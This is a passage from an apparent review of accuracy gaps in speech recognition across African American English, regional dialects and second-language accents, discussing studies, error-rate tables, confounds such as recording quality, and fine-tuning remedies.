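This is good evidence that pronunciation, rhythm and intonation are enough to produce a gap, but weaker evidence that grammar contributes nothing. The comparison's 206 phrases were all ones that a white Californian had also said, which excludes nearly every sentence with AAE grammar, almost certainly including "He a pastor." The perplexity test has a similar weakness. It averages over whole snippets, and the linguist found only about one grammatical feature in every 94 words, so the average would hide the effect of these features even if they cause many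 errors when they occur.

### Region and recording quality

The white speakers all lived in California and the Black speakers all lived in the eastern United States, so some of the gap could be due to region. Koenecke and colleagues acknowledge this but think AAE was the main cause, because errors rose with dialect density and because the two Californian sites had similar error rates even though one is the state capital and the other is rural.

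The argument from dialect density has a flaw, because recording quality is a confounder. In the table of sites, Princeville has both the densest dialect and the only cassette recordings. Tape adds hiss and loses some of the high frequencies that distinguish sounds such as "s" and "f", so it could raise the error rate whatever dialect people spoke.

Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, tested this with Whisper large-v2 and a later release of CORAAL covering six places. They also used a documentary in which Princeville residents talk about everyday subjects, much as they do in the CORAAL interviews, but which a film crew recorded with professional equipment. Whisper's WER was 29% on 316 utterances from the film and 56% on Princeville utterances from CORAAL. It was between 25% and 27% on the two Georgia sites, where linguists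 recorded digitally.

Taken at face value, this comparison means the tapes account for nearly half of Whisper's errors in Princeville. But the comparison isn't exact, because the film and the archive may not feature the same speakers, Li and colleagues didn't measure dialect density in either, and film editors tend to keep clips that are easy to follow.

The people of Princeville also seem to talk differently from those elsewhere in the archive. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on the transcripts from each site and used it to predict the transcripts from the others, and most of these models did worst on Princeville. Princeville therefore has both the most distinctive language and one of the poorest recording methods, and the archive alone isn't enough to tell how many of the errors each one causes.

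Tape recordings do not always have much higher error rates than digital ones. On whole interviews, including the interviewer's speech, Whisper had a WER of 22.1% on reel-to-reel tapes from Washington, DC, and 19.8% on recent digital recordings from the same city. Its WER was higher, at 26.6%, on digital recordings from Manhattan, where interviewees had no microphone of their own.

The confounding therefore affects the size of the 2020 gap more than its existence. Without Princeville, the audit still has 39 digitally recorded speakers in Washington, whose median WER of 31% is about twice that of the white speakers. The Rochester interviews, also digital and from the same year, contain about half as many AAE features per word as the Washington ones. Their median WER is 11 percentage points lower, which a difference in recording format can't explain. The audit still lacks a comparison between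 Black and white speakers from the same place.

### Four ethnic groups in one region

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares four groups of speakers while keeping region, recording quality and wording nearly the same. The recordings come from an archive of speakers in Washington State, all native English speakers who had lived in the region for a long time. The researchers chose two men and two women from each group: African American, white, ChicanX (of Mexican descent) and Yakama, a Native American people of the region. Each of the 16 people read words aloud in the frame "write ___ today".

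The researchers ran about four hours of this speech through the 2022 versions of four commercial systems. The table shows the WER in percent.

| System | African American | White | ChicanX | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9 | 7 | 13 | 12 |
| Apple | 24 | 14 | 24 | 24 |
| Google | 26 | 16 | 21 | 23 |
| IBM | 21 | 21 | 35 | 23 |
| Average | 20 | 15 | 23 | 21 |

African American speakers still had a higher error rate than white speakers from the same region, which answers part of the objection to the 2020 audit. Their rate was about a third higher, whereas Koenecke and colleagues found a rate nearly twice as high. The smaller gap could be due to newer systems, more uniform recordings, and the reading task, since people use fewer dialect features when reading a word list than when telling a story. IBM's system had no gap between African American and white speakers, but its error rate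 on ChicanX speakers was 14 percentage points higher than on either group.

Each group has only four speakers, so one speaker with a WER 20 points above the other three would raise the group's average by five points, which is equal to the whole difference between African American and white speakers. The direction of the result agrees with earlier work, but these figures are not reliable estimates for whole communities.

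Scott and colleagues also tried to identify the sounds responsible for the errors. They compared phonetic transcripts of what people said with the standard pronunciation of what each system wrote, and looked for errors that coincided with known dialect features. Two of these features involve vowels. Many Americans, especially in the West, pronounce "cot" and "caught" alike, but some speakers keep them apart, and the systems wrote "cot" when those speakers said "caught". The other feature is pronouncing "pin" and "pen" alike.

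The researchers conclude that pronunciation drives the gap and that these vowels matter most for African American speakers. Their counts offer little support for this. Apple's system made 1,854 errors on the African American speakers, and 13 of these coincided with the three features the researchers report results for. For white speakers, 10 of the 1,218 errors did. Both shares are under 1%, because the recordings contained only a few annotated examples per person. A fixed sentence such as "write pen today" also cannot show whether grammar causes errors, because everyone who reads it uses the same grammar.

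### Dropped consonants and missing verbs

To measure the effect of grammar, researchers need recordings in which grammar varies. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) used natural interviews to compare one feature of pronunciation with one of grammar.

In consonant cluster reduction, a speaker may drop the last consonant of a word that ends in two, so that "test" becomes "tes'" and "cold" becomes "col'". Speakers of most English dialects do this to some extent, and it follows rules. They drop the "t" more often in "first place", where a consonant follows, than in "first area", where a vowel does. A recognizer may mistake the shortened word for another one. Scott and colleagues found "next" transcribed as "neck" and "test" as "tess".

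The grammatical feature is the null copula, the omission of "is" or "are", as in "he a pastor". It doesn't extend to the past tense, so "he was a pastor" keeps its verb. Speakers leave out a word that the decoder predicts, but the words they do say have their usual sounds.

Mojarad and Tang analyzed 10,036 utterances (stretches of speech between pauses, often shorter than a sentence) by 223 speakers from all eight parts of CORAAL. Of these, 4,891 contained only a word that could lose its final consonant, 2,706 contained only a place where AAE allows speakers to omit the verb, and 2,439 contained both. Within each set, the researchers compared utterances that had the AAE form with those that had the standard form, using a statistical model that accounted for age, gender and other differences between speakers.

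They tested five models. Two are Kaldi systems with separate acoustic and language models, trained on 250 and 2,500 hours of speech. Two are versions of wav2vec 2.0, a neural network that learns from unlabeled audio. Its developers then trained both versions to transcribe audiobooks, and neither uses a language model here. The fifth is the smallest English version of Whisper. The table gives each model's overall WER in percent and how many percentage points each feature added to an utterance's WER when the other feature was absent.

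| Model | Overall WER | Added by a missing verb | Added by a reduced cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 28.5 | 11.7 | 0.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 42.1 | 13.0 | 2.9 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 47.9 | 11.1 | 1.7 |
| Kaldi, 2,500 hours | 55.3 | 13.6 | 0.3 |
| Kaldi, 250 hours | 56.4 | 9.7 | 0.8 |

A missing verb raised the error rate by roughly 10 to 14 percentage points in every model. A reduced consonant cluster had a much smaller effect, which in this analysis was statistically significant only in the large wav2vec 2.0 model. But the odds that a model would transcribe the word itself exactly were 1.2 to 2.2 times as high when the speaker pronounced the whole cluster.

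*Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, offers a reason why the damage is limited. It examines the vectors that the encoders of two small models compute for words ending in "nt" or "nd" when the speaker drops the last consonant, leaving only the "n". A simple classifier trained on the vectors for that "n" learned to tell the two endings apart. With vectors from the best layers, it correctly labeled more than 93% of fully pronounced examples, compared with about 50% for guessing.

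The dropped consonant apparently leaves traces, perhaps in the length or quality of the sounds before it, and the encoder preserves them. Alternatively, the vectors may encode the whole word based on its context, in which case the classifier needs no trace of the consonant.

### Do the two features make each other worse?

People who use one AAE feature often use others in the same sentence. A recognizer that mishears one word has worse context for guessing the next, so two features together might cost more than the sum of their separate costs. In simplified form, the model that Mojarad and Tang used to test this is

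WER = a + b·C + d·V + e·(C × V),

where C is 1 if the utterance has a reduced cluster and 0 otherwise, V is 1 if the verb is missing, and a is the error rate with neither. If e is zero, the effects add up. If e is positive, they compound.

The estimates of the interaction e ranged from −1.0 to −3.1 percentage points, and none differed reliably from zero. Their uncertainty runs from about −8 to +4 points, so a moderate interaction in either direction is still possible. The test is also limited because adding and compounding predict nearly the same total when one effect is close to zero. In the utterances with both features, Whisper's WER rose by 9.0 points for a missing verb and 0.2 for a reduced cluster.

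The researchers therefore also tested whether each model transcribed the word with the cluster exactly. This test was more informative, because a reduced cluster lowered the odds of success in four of the five models. The effects again added up. Unexpectedly, a missing "is" or "are" elsewhere in the utterance also lowered the odds in all five models, although the study doesn't show how a missing verb affects the transcription of other words.

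### Grammar against pronunciation

These results seem to contradict Koenecke and colleagues, who found no sign that grammar caused the gap. The rarity of grammatical features explains much of the disagreement. In the 2020 sample, 100 words of AAE contained about seven pronunciation features and one grammatical feature. A feature that adds 10 points to the error rate of the few utterances that contain it may still explain little of an average gap. Mojarad and Tang chose only utterances that could contain one of their features, so their study doesn't show how much pronunciation or grammar contributes to the total error on AAE.

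The scoring also treats the features differently. CORAAL's transcribers wrote "test" even when the speaker said "tes'", but they left out the verb when the speaker did. A model is therefore marked wrong for writing "tes", which matches the sound, and for writing "he's a pastor" when the speaker said "he a pastor". Since the utterances are short, one inserted verb raises the error rate a lot. Mojarad and Tang didn't check what the models wrote at these points, so we don't know how much of the effect comes from inserted verbs.

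Weaknesses in the data probably exaggerate the difference between the features. Software decided whether each speaker had reduced a consonant cluster. It matched one human annotator on 64% of a sample of words and the other on 41%, while the annotators matched each other on 60%. Labeling errors mix reduced and unreduced words together, which makes the effect of reduction look smaller than it is.

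The estimated effect of the missing verb, however, may be too large. In the set with both features, most utterances that kept the verb came from recent digital interviews in Washington, DC, whereas those without it came from a wider range of recordings, some made in the 1960s. Li and colleagues found the same confounding in the 2020 audit, and Mojarad and Tang name it as a limitation of their own study.

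Even so, other work supports the finding that grammar matters. In AAE, "she be working" means that she usually works, not that she is working now. *Language technology practitioners as language managers* describes a 2020 study by Joshua Martin and Kevin Tang, which showed that Google's service handled this "habitual be" badly.

Both features still increased errors in systems with better overall accuracy. The larger wav2vec 2.0 had an overall WER 5.8 points lower than the smaller one, but a missing verb hurt its accuracy slightly more. Mojarad and Tang tested no large Whisper model and no system with an LLM as its decoder. An LLM decoder may use context well enough to recover a reduced word, but it may also be more likely to insert the "missing" verb because AAE is rare in its training text. By one estimate that Mojarad and Tang cite, AAE makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents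 in public collections of training text.

Other features of pronunciation can affect error rates even if consonant clusters have little effect. Lai and Holliday (2023), in *Exploring Sources of Racial Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, measured the rhythm of people reading aloud. Error rates were higher for AAE speakers whose vowels varied more in length, but rhythm made no difference for speakers of General American English. Because rhythm is spread over the whole sentence, checking one word at a time can't detect it.

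### Vowels in Appalachia

Regional dialects offer another way to separate the causes, because many differ from the standard mainly in their sounds. Lai, van Hell and Lipski (2025), in *Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, compared two groups from the Appalachian region of the United States, one from eastern Tennessee with a Southern accent and one from central Pennsylvania without it. Both groups read aloud, so differences in grammar have little effect on the comparison.

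In a summary for the Linguistic Society of America's *Meet the Authors Webinar* in December 2026, Lai reports that the system recognized the Tennessee speakers' vowels less accurately throughout. Half of the errors on their speech came from the Southern Vowel Shift, in which several vowels move toward the positions of others. The best-known change turns the vowel of "ride", which glides from "ah" to "ee", into a single long "ah". Many Southerners do this in "ride" but not in "right", while people in parts of Appalachia do it in both, so "right" sounds close to "raht".

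The mechanism resembles one of the problems with children's voices. A Tennessee speaker's formants differ because of tongue movement rather than a short vocal tract, but in both cases the energy lies at frequencies the encoder has learned to associate with another vowel. The decoder then has to identify the word from its context.

Lai's spot-check of a newer end-to-end system suggested that the errors persist. Lai also reviewed interviews with the same speakers about their accents. Some described adjusting or suppressing their speech, but the errors on their recordings were still mostly tied to shifted vowels. People can avoid words that sound too local, but few notice the exact position of their vowels, let alone control it.

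### Local words in Newcastle

Newcastle English, spoken in north-east England, differs from standard English in vocabulary and grammar as well as pronunciation. In *Automatic Speech Recognition Biases in Newcastle English*, Serditova, Tang and Steffens (2025) sorted a sample of a recognizer's errors by cause by hand. According to a summary by Mojarad and Tang, variation in pronunciation accounted for most of the errors. Local vocabulary and non-standard grammar also contributed, and these dialect features explained the errors better than a speaker's age or gender did.

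That order of importance agrees with what Koenecke and colleagues concluded about AAE using a different method. Sorting errors by hand has limits, since one wrong word can have two causes. For example, an unfamiliar vowel may make several words possible, and an unusual sentence may then lead the decoder to pick the wrong one.

The second half of *Automatic Speech Recognition Biases in Newcastle English* is a case study of two local pronouns, "yous" (plural "you") and "wor" ("our"). Even a recognizer with an excellent acoustic model can fail on such words, because they seldom appear in the transcripts and text it was trained on.

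If a recognizer turns "wor" into "our", the word error rate (WER) rises, but the reader loses the dialect form and not the meaning. If it turns "yous" into "you", the transcript looks normal, but the reader can no longer tell whether the speaker meant one person or several.

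## Second-language accents, and whether newer systems or more data close the gap

Recognizers also make more errors on people who speak English with a second-language accent, even when they use only standard words. Someone reading English aloud with a Vietnamese accent, for example, pronounces many words with the sounds and rhythm of Vietnamese. The number of additional errors depends on the speaker's first language, whether the speaker is reading or talking freely, and the recognizer.

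### How a first language shapes the sounds of a second

Learners who meet a sound that their first language lacks may imitate it or replace it with the closest one they know. *Amélioration des Performances des Systèmes Automatiques de Reconnaissance de la Parole* (2007) gives the examples of French speakers who pronounce the "th" of "this" as "z" or "s", and Greek speakers who pronounce the English "h" more like the "ch" in "loch". If a speaker says "breathe" with a "z" for the "th", a recognizer can match the sounds correctly and still output the wrong word, "breeze".

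Learners also carry over habits about how sounds combine. Mandarin allows few consonants at the end of a syllable, so a Mandarin speaker may add a short vowel after an English word that ends in a consonant. Learners may also stress words differently. English speakers make one syllable of a word longer and louder, and weaken the vowels in the others. A learner who stresses the first syllable of "dessert" says something close to "desert". A learner who gives every syllable the same weight pronounces full vowels where most of the training speech had weak ones.

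*Investigating the Sensitivity of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems to Phonetic Variation* (O'Neill and Carson-Berndsen, 2023) traces how second-language pronunciations affect transcripts. It uses L2-ARCTIC, a public collection of English sentences read by 24 people with six first languages between them. The recognizer was a version of wav2vec 2.0 without a language model, so it could output non-words that show roughly which sounds the network matched. When a Mandarin speaker read "It was simple in its way and no virtue of his", the output had "simbol" for "simple" and "ease" for "his".

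The researchers counted which sounds the recognizer replaced for each speaker. When they grouped speakers by these counts alone, people with the same first language tended to end up together, so the errors are systematic. For one Hindi speaker, the recognizer's most common error was replacing "t" with "d". English speakers start a word like "time" with a puff of air after the "t", which helps distinguish it from "d". This speaker pronounced "t" without the puff or with the tongue curled back, and the recognizer had been trained mainly on recordings of North Americans reading audiobooks.

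The table compares the recognizer with human annotators on some of the sounds it got wrong most often.

| First language | Intended sound | Recognizer got it right (%) | Annotators judged it correct (%) | Most common substitute in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | vowel of "boy" | 57.5 | 95.0 | vowel of "buy" |
| Vietnamese | "j" in "judge" | 55.6 | 32.3 | "ch" |
| Mandarin | "th" in "think" | 70.2 | 50.9 | "s" |
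| Spanish | "th" in "think" | 74.1 | 39.7 | "t" |
| Arabic | "p" | 76.0 | 71.4 | "b" |

The annotators usually named the same substitute sound as the recognizer, but their counts of how often a sound was wrong differed from its error rates. They judged about 40% of the Spanish speakers' "th" sounds correct, while the recognizer got 74% right, perhaps because the surrounding sounds identified the word. For Hindi speakers' "boy" vowel, the annotators judged more of the sounds correct than the recognizer got right. How strong an accent sounds to a person is therefore a poor guide to how many errors a recognizer will make.

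A system whose decoder has learned from text would usually output a real word instead of "simbol". In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) examined how a recent open recognizer transcribed 13 men with non-standard British accents. Most of the wrong words sounded like the ones the men had said, and most changed the meaning.

### Which first languages cause the most errors

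McGuire (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, tested five widely used systems on 100 sentences read by each L2-ARCTIC speaker, choosing only sentences made of common words. Four native speakers of US English had read the same sentences. McGuire used the match error rate, which divides the errors by all aligned words, including inserted ones, so it can't exceed 100%.

The large version of Whisper had an error rate of 0.7% on the US speakers, 2.1% on Hindi speakers, between 3.3% and 5.3% on Korean, Spanish, Arabic and Chinese speakers, and 12.4% on Vietnamese speakers. All five systems did worst on this last group, but the test had only four Vietnamese speakers. Averaged over the systems, the error rate was 18.1% on the two men and 10.5% on the two women, so four other Vietnamese speakers could have given quite a different figure.

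Roll and Graham (2025), in *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, found a similar pattern in a wider range of accents. Nvidia's Canary had a WER of about 10% on people whose first language is tonal, meaning that pitch distinguishes words, as in Mandarin and Vietnamese. Its WER was about 5.5% on people whose first language uses stress, as English does. Speakers of tonal languages may carry pitch habits over into English, but the gap may also come from syllable structure, since Mandarin and Vietnamese allow few consonants at the end of a syllable. The comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

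### Sixteen systems from 2021 to 2025

Developers often expect larger models and more training data to reduce errors on accented speech along with all other errors. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, October 2026) tested this by running 16 systems, released between October 2021 and November 2025, on eight datasets that none of the developers had used for their own tests. The systems included several versions of Whisper, Canary, Google's Chirp 3, and two Meta models built to cover more than a thousand languages, MMS and Omnilingual.

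The eight datasets come from four collections, because the researchers counted reading and storytelling in L2-ARCTIC separately and split ALLSSTAR into four reading tasks. In each dataset they found the accent with the highest average WER across all 16 systems, and from that accent's WER they subtracted the WER on a standard accent, which was mainstream US English in seven datasets and southern British English in the other.

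The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, between Irish and southern British English, to 26 points, between Vietnamese-accented and US readers of *The Little Prince*. The gap declined significantly over time in only two datasets, the British and Irish one and the read-aloud part of L2-ARCTIC. But on L2-ARCTIC, the system that did best on Vietnamese speakers still had a gap of 10 points. On the British and Irish recordings, the gap grew with each of the last few releases and ended at 9.2 points, equal to its average over the whole period.

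Metzger and colleagues also measured how much accuracy users can lose by moving to a newer system. They averaged the increase in WER across all pairs of systems in which the later one did worse on an accent. The table shows these averages in percentage points.

| Recordings | Worst-served accent | Average loss on that accent | Average loss on the standard accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-ARCTIC, read | Vietnamese | 11.4 | 3.9 |
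| L2-ARCTIC, unscripted | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| British and Irish accents | Irish | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| ALLSSTAR, *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| ALLSSTAR, Declaration of Human Rights | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| ALLSSTAR, short sentences, first list | Nkore | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| ALLSSTAR, short sentences, second list | Nkore | 14.1 | 2.7 |

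The difference was statistically significant in every dataset except the Speech Accent Archive and the British and Irish one. The largest single loss was 65 points, between the second large version of Whisper (December 2022) and MMS (May 2023), on short sentences read by speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language. Smaller losses also affect meaning. The first large version of Whisper correctly transcribed a Nkore speaker reading "the salt shaker is empty", but Canary, released almost three years later, output "the sword sheikah is empty".

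### How far the design affects the result

Choosing the worst accent makes the gaps larger. ALLSSTAR has 102 second-language speakers with 21 first languages, about five per language, and the highest average among 21 such small groups will usually be high partly by chance. The gaps of 9 to 26 points therefore describe the worst-served group in each dataset, not a typical second-language speaker. One of those groups, the Irish speakers, grew up with English. In the unscripted part of L2-ARCTIC, the only standard-accent speech is a single recording of one of the researchers.

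Comparing losses has a related problem. A WER of 40% on an accent has more room to move up and down than a WER of 3%, so larger losses on the worst-served accent are partly arithmetic.

The 65-point loss also comes from comparing two different models, Whisper and MMS, rather than successive versions of one product. Meta built MMS to cover as many languages as possible, and Meta's report acknowledged that Whisper was more accurate on some standard tests. Few people would have switched from Whisper to MMS to transcribe English. Metzger and colleagues defend comparing unlike models because they want to describe the field as a whole, and the field ranks its models by error rate. This is a reasonable way to show that newer models aren't necessarily more accurate, but it can't show that any developer's own successive versions got worse.

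The test could also easily have missed a moderate decline in the six datasets where it found no significant one. With 16 systems, a rank correlation between date and gap has to be at least about 0.5 in size to count as significant. The study does show that large gaps remain, since some of the latest systems still had gaps of about 10 points on simple read sentences and 20 points on unscripted speech.

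### Gaps in points and gaps as ratios

Whether the gap is growing also depends on how researchers measure it. Roll and Graham measured it as the difference between the second-language and native WERs, divided by the native WER. In their test of ten models, this relative gap was 244% for the smallest Whisper model and 504% for the medium one, and they concluded that disparities get worse as models improve.

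In percentage points, however, the gap shrank. When the reported rates are averaged, the smallest Whisper model had a WER of 5.5% on native speakers and 19.0% on second-language speakers, a gap of 13.5 points. The medium model had WERs of 2.2% and 12.8%, a gap of 10.6 points. The ratio of second-language to native WER grew because the native WER fell by a larger proportion, but the larger model still gets fewer words wrong for second-language speakers.

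Many of the native and second-language recordings in these averages also come from different collections. Some of the native speakers were reading in a laboratory, while some of the second-language speakers were taking English tests. The cleanest comparison is the Speech Accent Archive, in which everyone reads the same paragraph. The smallest Whisper model had a WER of 3.6% on its native speakers and 11.9% on its second-language speakers, and the large model had 0.9% and 4.2%.

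Newer systems show a similar pattern on unscripted speech. For *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026), Beck, Beranek and colleagues recorded 129 hours of role-played customer calls by 156 people with 14 accents of English. The speakers all come from the regions whose accents they represent, and English may be a first language for some, such as many Singaporeans. The recordings are new, so none of the 12 open models tested could have seen them in training. The table shows the WER in percent for some of the accents, both as an average over the 12 models and for the most accurate one, Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR 1.7B.

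| Accent | Average of 12 models | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Australian | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| General American | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| Southern US | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| African American | 10.1 | 7.2 |
| Indian | 13.9 | 10.3 |
| Scottish | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| Chinese | 14.6 | 10.3 |
| Singaporean | 14.8 | 10.9 |

In 11 of the 12 models, the highest WER for any accent was about two to three times the lowest, whatever the model's overall accuracy. The exception was the second large Whisper model, which had a WER of 33.0% on Indian speakers. A more accurate model therefore tends to reduce errors for every accent without making the rates more equal. Each accent has only 10 to 16 speakers, so differences of a percentage point or two between accents mean little.

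### Do LLM decoders widen the gaps?

An LLM decoder may favor standard English, which could lead to more errors on other speakers. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues tested this in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (April 2026) with nine models and about 43,000 utterances. Some came from Fair-Speech, in which Americans of seven ethnic groups read the same prompts, and the rest from Common Voice, in which volunteers read sentences and report their own accents. The table shows WERs in percent.

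| Model | Language model in the decoder | Black speakers | White speakers | Indian accent | US accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | none | 41.6 | 26.3 | 25.2 | 16.4 |
| Whisper small | learned from transcripts | 18.6 | 10.5 | 17.6 | 11.5 |
| Whisper medium | learned from transcripts | 12.4 | 9.8 | 13.2 | 8.8 |
| Whisper large-v3 | learned from transcripts | 10.2 | 9.4 | 19.0 | 7.5 |
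| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | LLM | 11.0 | 3.0 | 11.1 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | LLM | 8.5 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | LLM | 11.7 | 4.9 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Granite Speech 2B | LLM | 13.4 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 8.3 |
| Granite Speech 8B | LLM | 12.1 | 7.6 | 12.9 | 10.6 |

Ginjala and colleagues conclude that LLM decoders don't widen racial gaps, but this depends on how the gap is measured. They divide the highest WER among the ethnic groups by the lowest, which gives 2.28 for the larger Granite, an IBM model with an LLM decoder, and between 3.13 and 4.04 for the Whisper models. The lowest Whisper rates were for Asian speakers. Between Black and white speakers alone, the difference in WER was 0.8 percentage points for the large Whisper and between 3.4 and 8.0 for the five models with LLM decoders. Black speakers still got their best transcripts from one of those five, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, but white speakers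 gained far more from it. The models also differ in their training data, so the decoder may not be the reason for the larger differences.

Because everyone read prepared sentences, the study can't show whether LLM decoders add the verbs that AAE speakers leave out in conversation.

The models with LLM decoders did better on accents. The large Whisper had a higher WER on Indian-accented speech than the small one because it inserted 9.6 words for every 100 spoken, compared with 1.5 for the medium version. About 43% of the inserted words came from loops, such as "the 1st day of the 1st day of", and others came from invented sentences. For example, Whisper transcribed "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". A loop can add dozens of words, so a few recordings may account for much of the rise. All five models with LLM decoders inserted fewer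 than 3.1 words per 100 on the same recordings.

Pauses can also cause insertions, and people speaking a second language often pause to plan. When the researchers added long silences to the recordings, the large Whisper model's WER rose from 7.7% to 30.4% on speakers from England but fell from 19.2% to 14.5% on Indian speakers. Results on clean recordings therefore may not predict which group a system will transcribe worst in practice.

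Ginjala and colleagues think the encoder matters more than the size of the LLM for how evenly a system performs across accents. Of the five models, the Granite models compress the audio most before passing it to the LLM, and their WERs varied most across accents. This evidence comes from three model families with different training data. Size also mattered within one family, since the larger Qwen3-ASR had considerably more even WERs than the smaller one at the same low compression.

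### Reading aloud and unscripted speech

Estimates of the accent gap range from almost nothing to more than 20 points, partly because speaking tasks differ. People reading aloud follow a text that sets their words and grammar, but people choosing their own words in a second language also hesitate, repeat themselves, start again and use unusual phrases. McGuire tested the systems on 22 L2-ARCTIC speakers telling a story about two people who mix up their suitcases. In 26 minutes of speech, the speakers said "um" or "uh" 157 times and produced phrases such as "he found that he took uh he found".

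Error rates on unscripted speech depend on what the reference transcript includes. Many systems leave out hesitations to make the text easier to read, and each omission counts as an error if the reference includes the hesitation. Rev's service had the highest error rate of the five systems on read sentences, 8.6%, and the lowest on the stories, 6.3%. McGuire also found missing words in the collection's story transcripts, corrected them and repeated the analysis. Metzger and colleagues used recordings of the same stories in their unscripted comparison.

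Many of the errors on unscripted speech are in words that matter little. *The Impact of ASR on the Automatic Analysis of Linguistic Complexity* (2021) reports WERs of about 18% on spontaneous second-language speech, with most errors in hesitations and in short words such as "a" and "the". Individual speakers' WERs ranged from 10% to 30%, so a group average is a poor predictor of any one speaker's WER.

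Reading aloud can also widen the gap. In *Automatic Speech Recognition of Non-Native Child Speech for Language Learning Applications* (2023), recognizers did better on Dutch children who read aloud than on those who spoke freely, but native speakers, who read more fluently, benefited most. Using volunteers may reduce the gap. Roll and Graham found almost no difference between native and second-language speakers on Common Voice, where people choose to record themselves and recording conditions vary widely.

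### Adding speech from one dialect

Training on more speech from the people a system serves badly is the obvious remedy, but developers first have to find that speech. Google researchers had an early success with *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English with Audio Classification* (Garg, Huo and colleagues, 2023). They wanted voice searches in African American English (AAE) but had only long recordings, such as the CORAAL interviews. They trained a classifier on these recordings to distinguish AAE from other varieties, then used it with rough location data to select about 8.5 million untranscribed voice searches. A larger recognizer transcribed these utterances, and the team fine-tuned its voice-search model on the audio and transcripts.

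The word error rate on African American English fell from 6.5% to 6.0%, while the rate on mainstream American English stayed at 5.2%. The choice of data mattered more than the amount. The rate on African American English was 6.1% with 3 million utterances from southern states and 6.3% with 5.5 million from the largest metropolitan areas.

The southern data also gave the smallest relative gap between the two varieties, 10.9%, compared with 15.5% for all the data. This was partly because the WER for mainstream speakers rose to 5.5%. AAE speakers got slightly better results with all the data, despite the larger gap. The researchers also used the same classifier to choose the test recordings, so the results don't cover AAE speakers whom it failed to identify.

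A developer can also change what training optimizes. Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all recordings, so a group that supplies 1% of them has little influence. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey, describes an alternative called distributionally robust optimization. It looks for the model parameters θ that minimize

max over groups g of L_g(θ),

where L_g is the average training error on group g. Training then concentrates on whichever group the model currently serves worst. This requires a group label for each recording, or software that sorts similar-sounding recordings into groups. A group may also have a high error because its recordings are noisy, in which case the extra training may achieve little.

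### What fine-tuning improves, and for whom

Fine-tuning usually helps most where recognition is worst to begin with. *Adapting Whisper for Lightweight and Efficient Automatic Speech Recognition of Children* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a collection of child speech cut the WER of three small Whisper models on that collection by 36% to 55%, and most for the smallest. The large models got worse, which the researchers attribute to too little data. In *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR)* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on Bible readings in Ghanaian languages and tested it on young people talking about health. It improved in every language, and most in Ewe, where its results had been worst.

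Part of the gain from fine-tuning can come from testing on sentences the model saw in training. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (2026) describes a test on 124 people with speech impairments whose voices were new to the model. In the most severely affected group, fine-tuning reduced the character error rate from 56% to 16% over all the recordings, but most of the sentences were also in the training data. On new sentences, the rate fell from 51.9% to 30.6%. That is still a large improvement, but the error rate for someone saying a new sentence would be about twice the overall 16%.

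Fine-tuning also helps more with speakers in the training data. *Mići Princ* (2026), named after a Chakavian translation of *The Little Prince*, reports that fine-tuning on this Croatian dialect cut word errors by 63% for two speakers in the training data, and by 45% and 40% for two others. New accents benefit less than new speakers of a familiar accent. *Mixture-of-Experts with Intermediate CTC Supervision for Accented Speech Recognition* (2026) describes a model with separate parts that specialize in different accents. The model made 18.4% fewer errors than the previous best model on accents in its training data, but only 5.9% fewer on others.

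Training on one group can help another. *Improving the Inclusivity of Dutch Speech Recognition by Fine-tuning Whisper* (2025) found that fine-tuning on native Dutch children reduced the WER from 38.5% to 26.7% on non-native children and from 42.1% to 28.4% on non-native adults. Fine-tuning on older native speakers helped both groups almost as much, but training on non-native speakers barely improved results for native children or older people. The researchers suggest that varied ages may help a model more than varied accents, or that all the groups benefited from the model's training on short, spontaneous sentences.

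Adult speech only partly substitutes for child speech in training. *Speech Recognition for Automatically Assessing Afrikaans and isiXhosa Preschool Oral Narratives* (2025) describes a model trained on adult recordings and then on five minutes of children's stories. Its word error rate was 4.8 points lower in Afrikaans and 6.5 points lower in isiXhosa than with the five minutes alone. With more child speech, adding the adult recordings no longer helped.

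### When fine-tuning makes a system worse

Fine-tuning can raise error rates even for the kind of speaker it is meant to help. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned their small Whisper model on the tutoring conversations in MyST and tested it on CSLU Kids. The table shows the WER in percent.

| Grade | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | 84.6 | 62.8 |
| 1 | 37.5 | 45.9 |
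| 2 | 28.0 | 40.7 |
| 3 | 23.1 | 43.6 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 31.7 |
| 5 | 18.7 | 33.4 |
| 6 | 30.3 | 57.2 |
| 7 | 26.3 | 51.5 |
| 8 | 22.0 | 54.2 |
| 9 | 23.1 | 53.4 |
| 10 | 22.4 | 47.2 |

The WER fell in kindergarten and rose in every other grade, including grades 3 to 5, although the training data came from children of that age. In kindergarten, Whisper inserted 21 words per 100 instead of 47, but it substituted slightly more.

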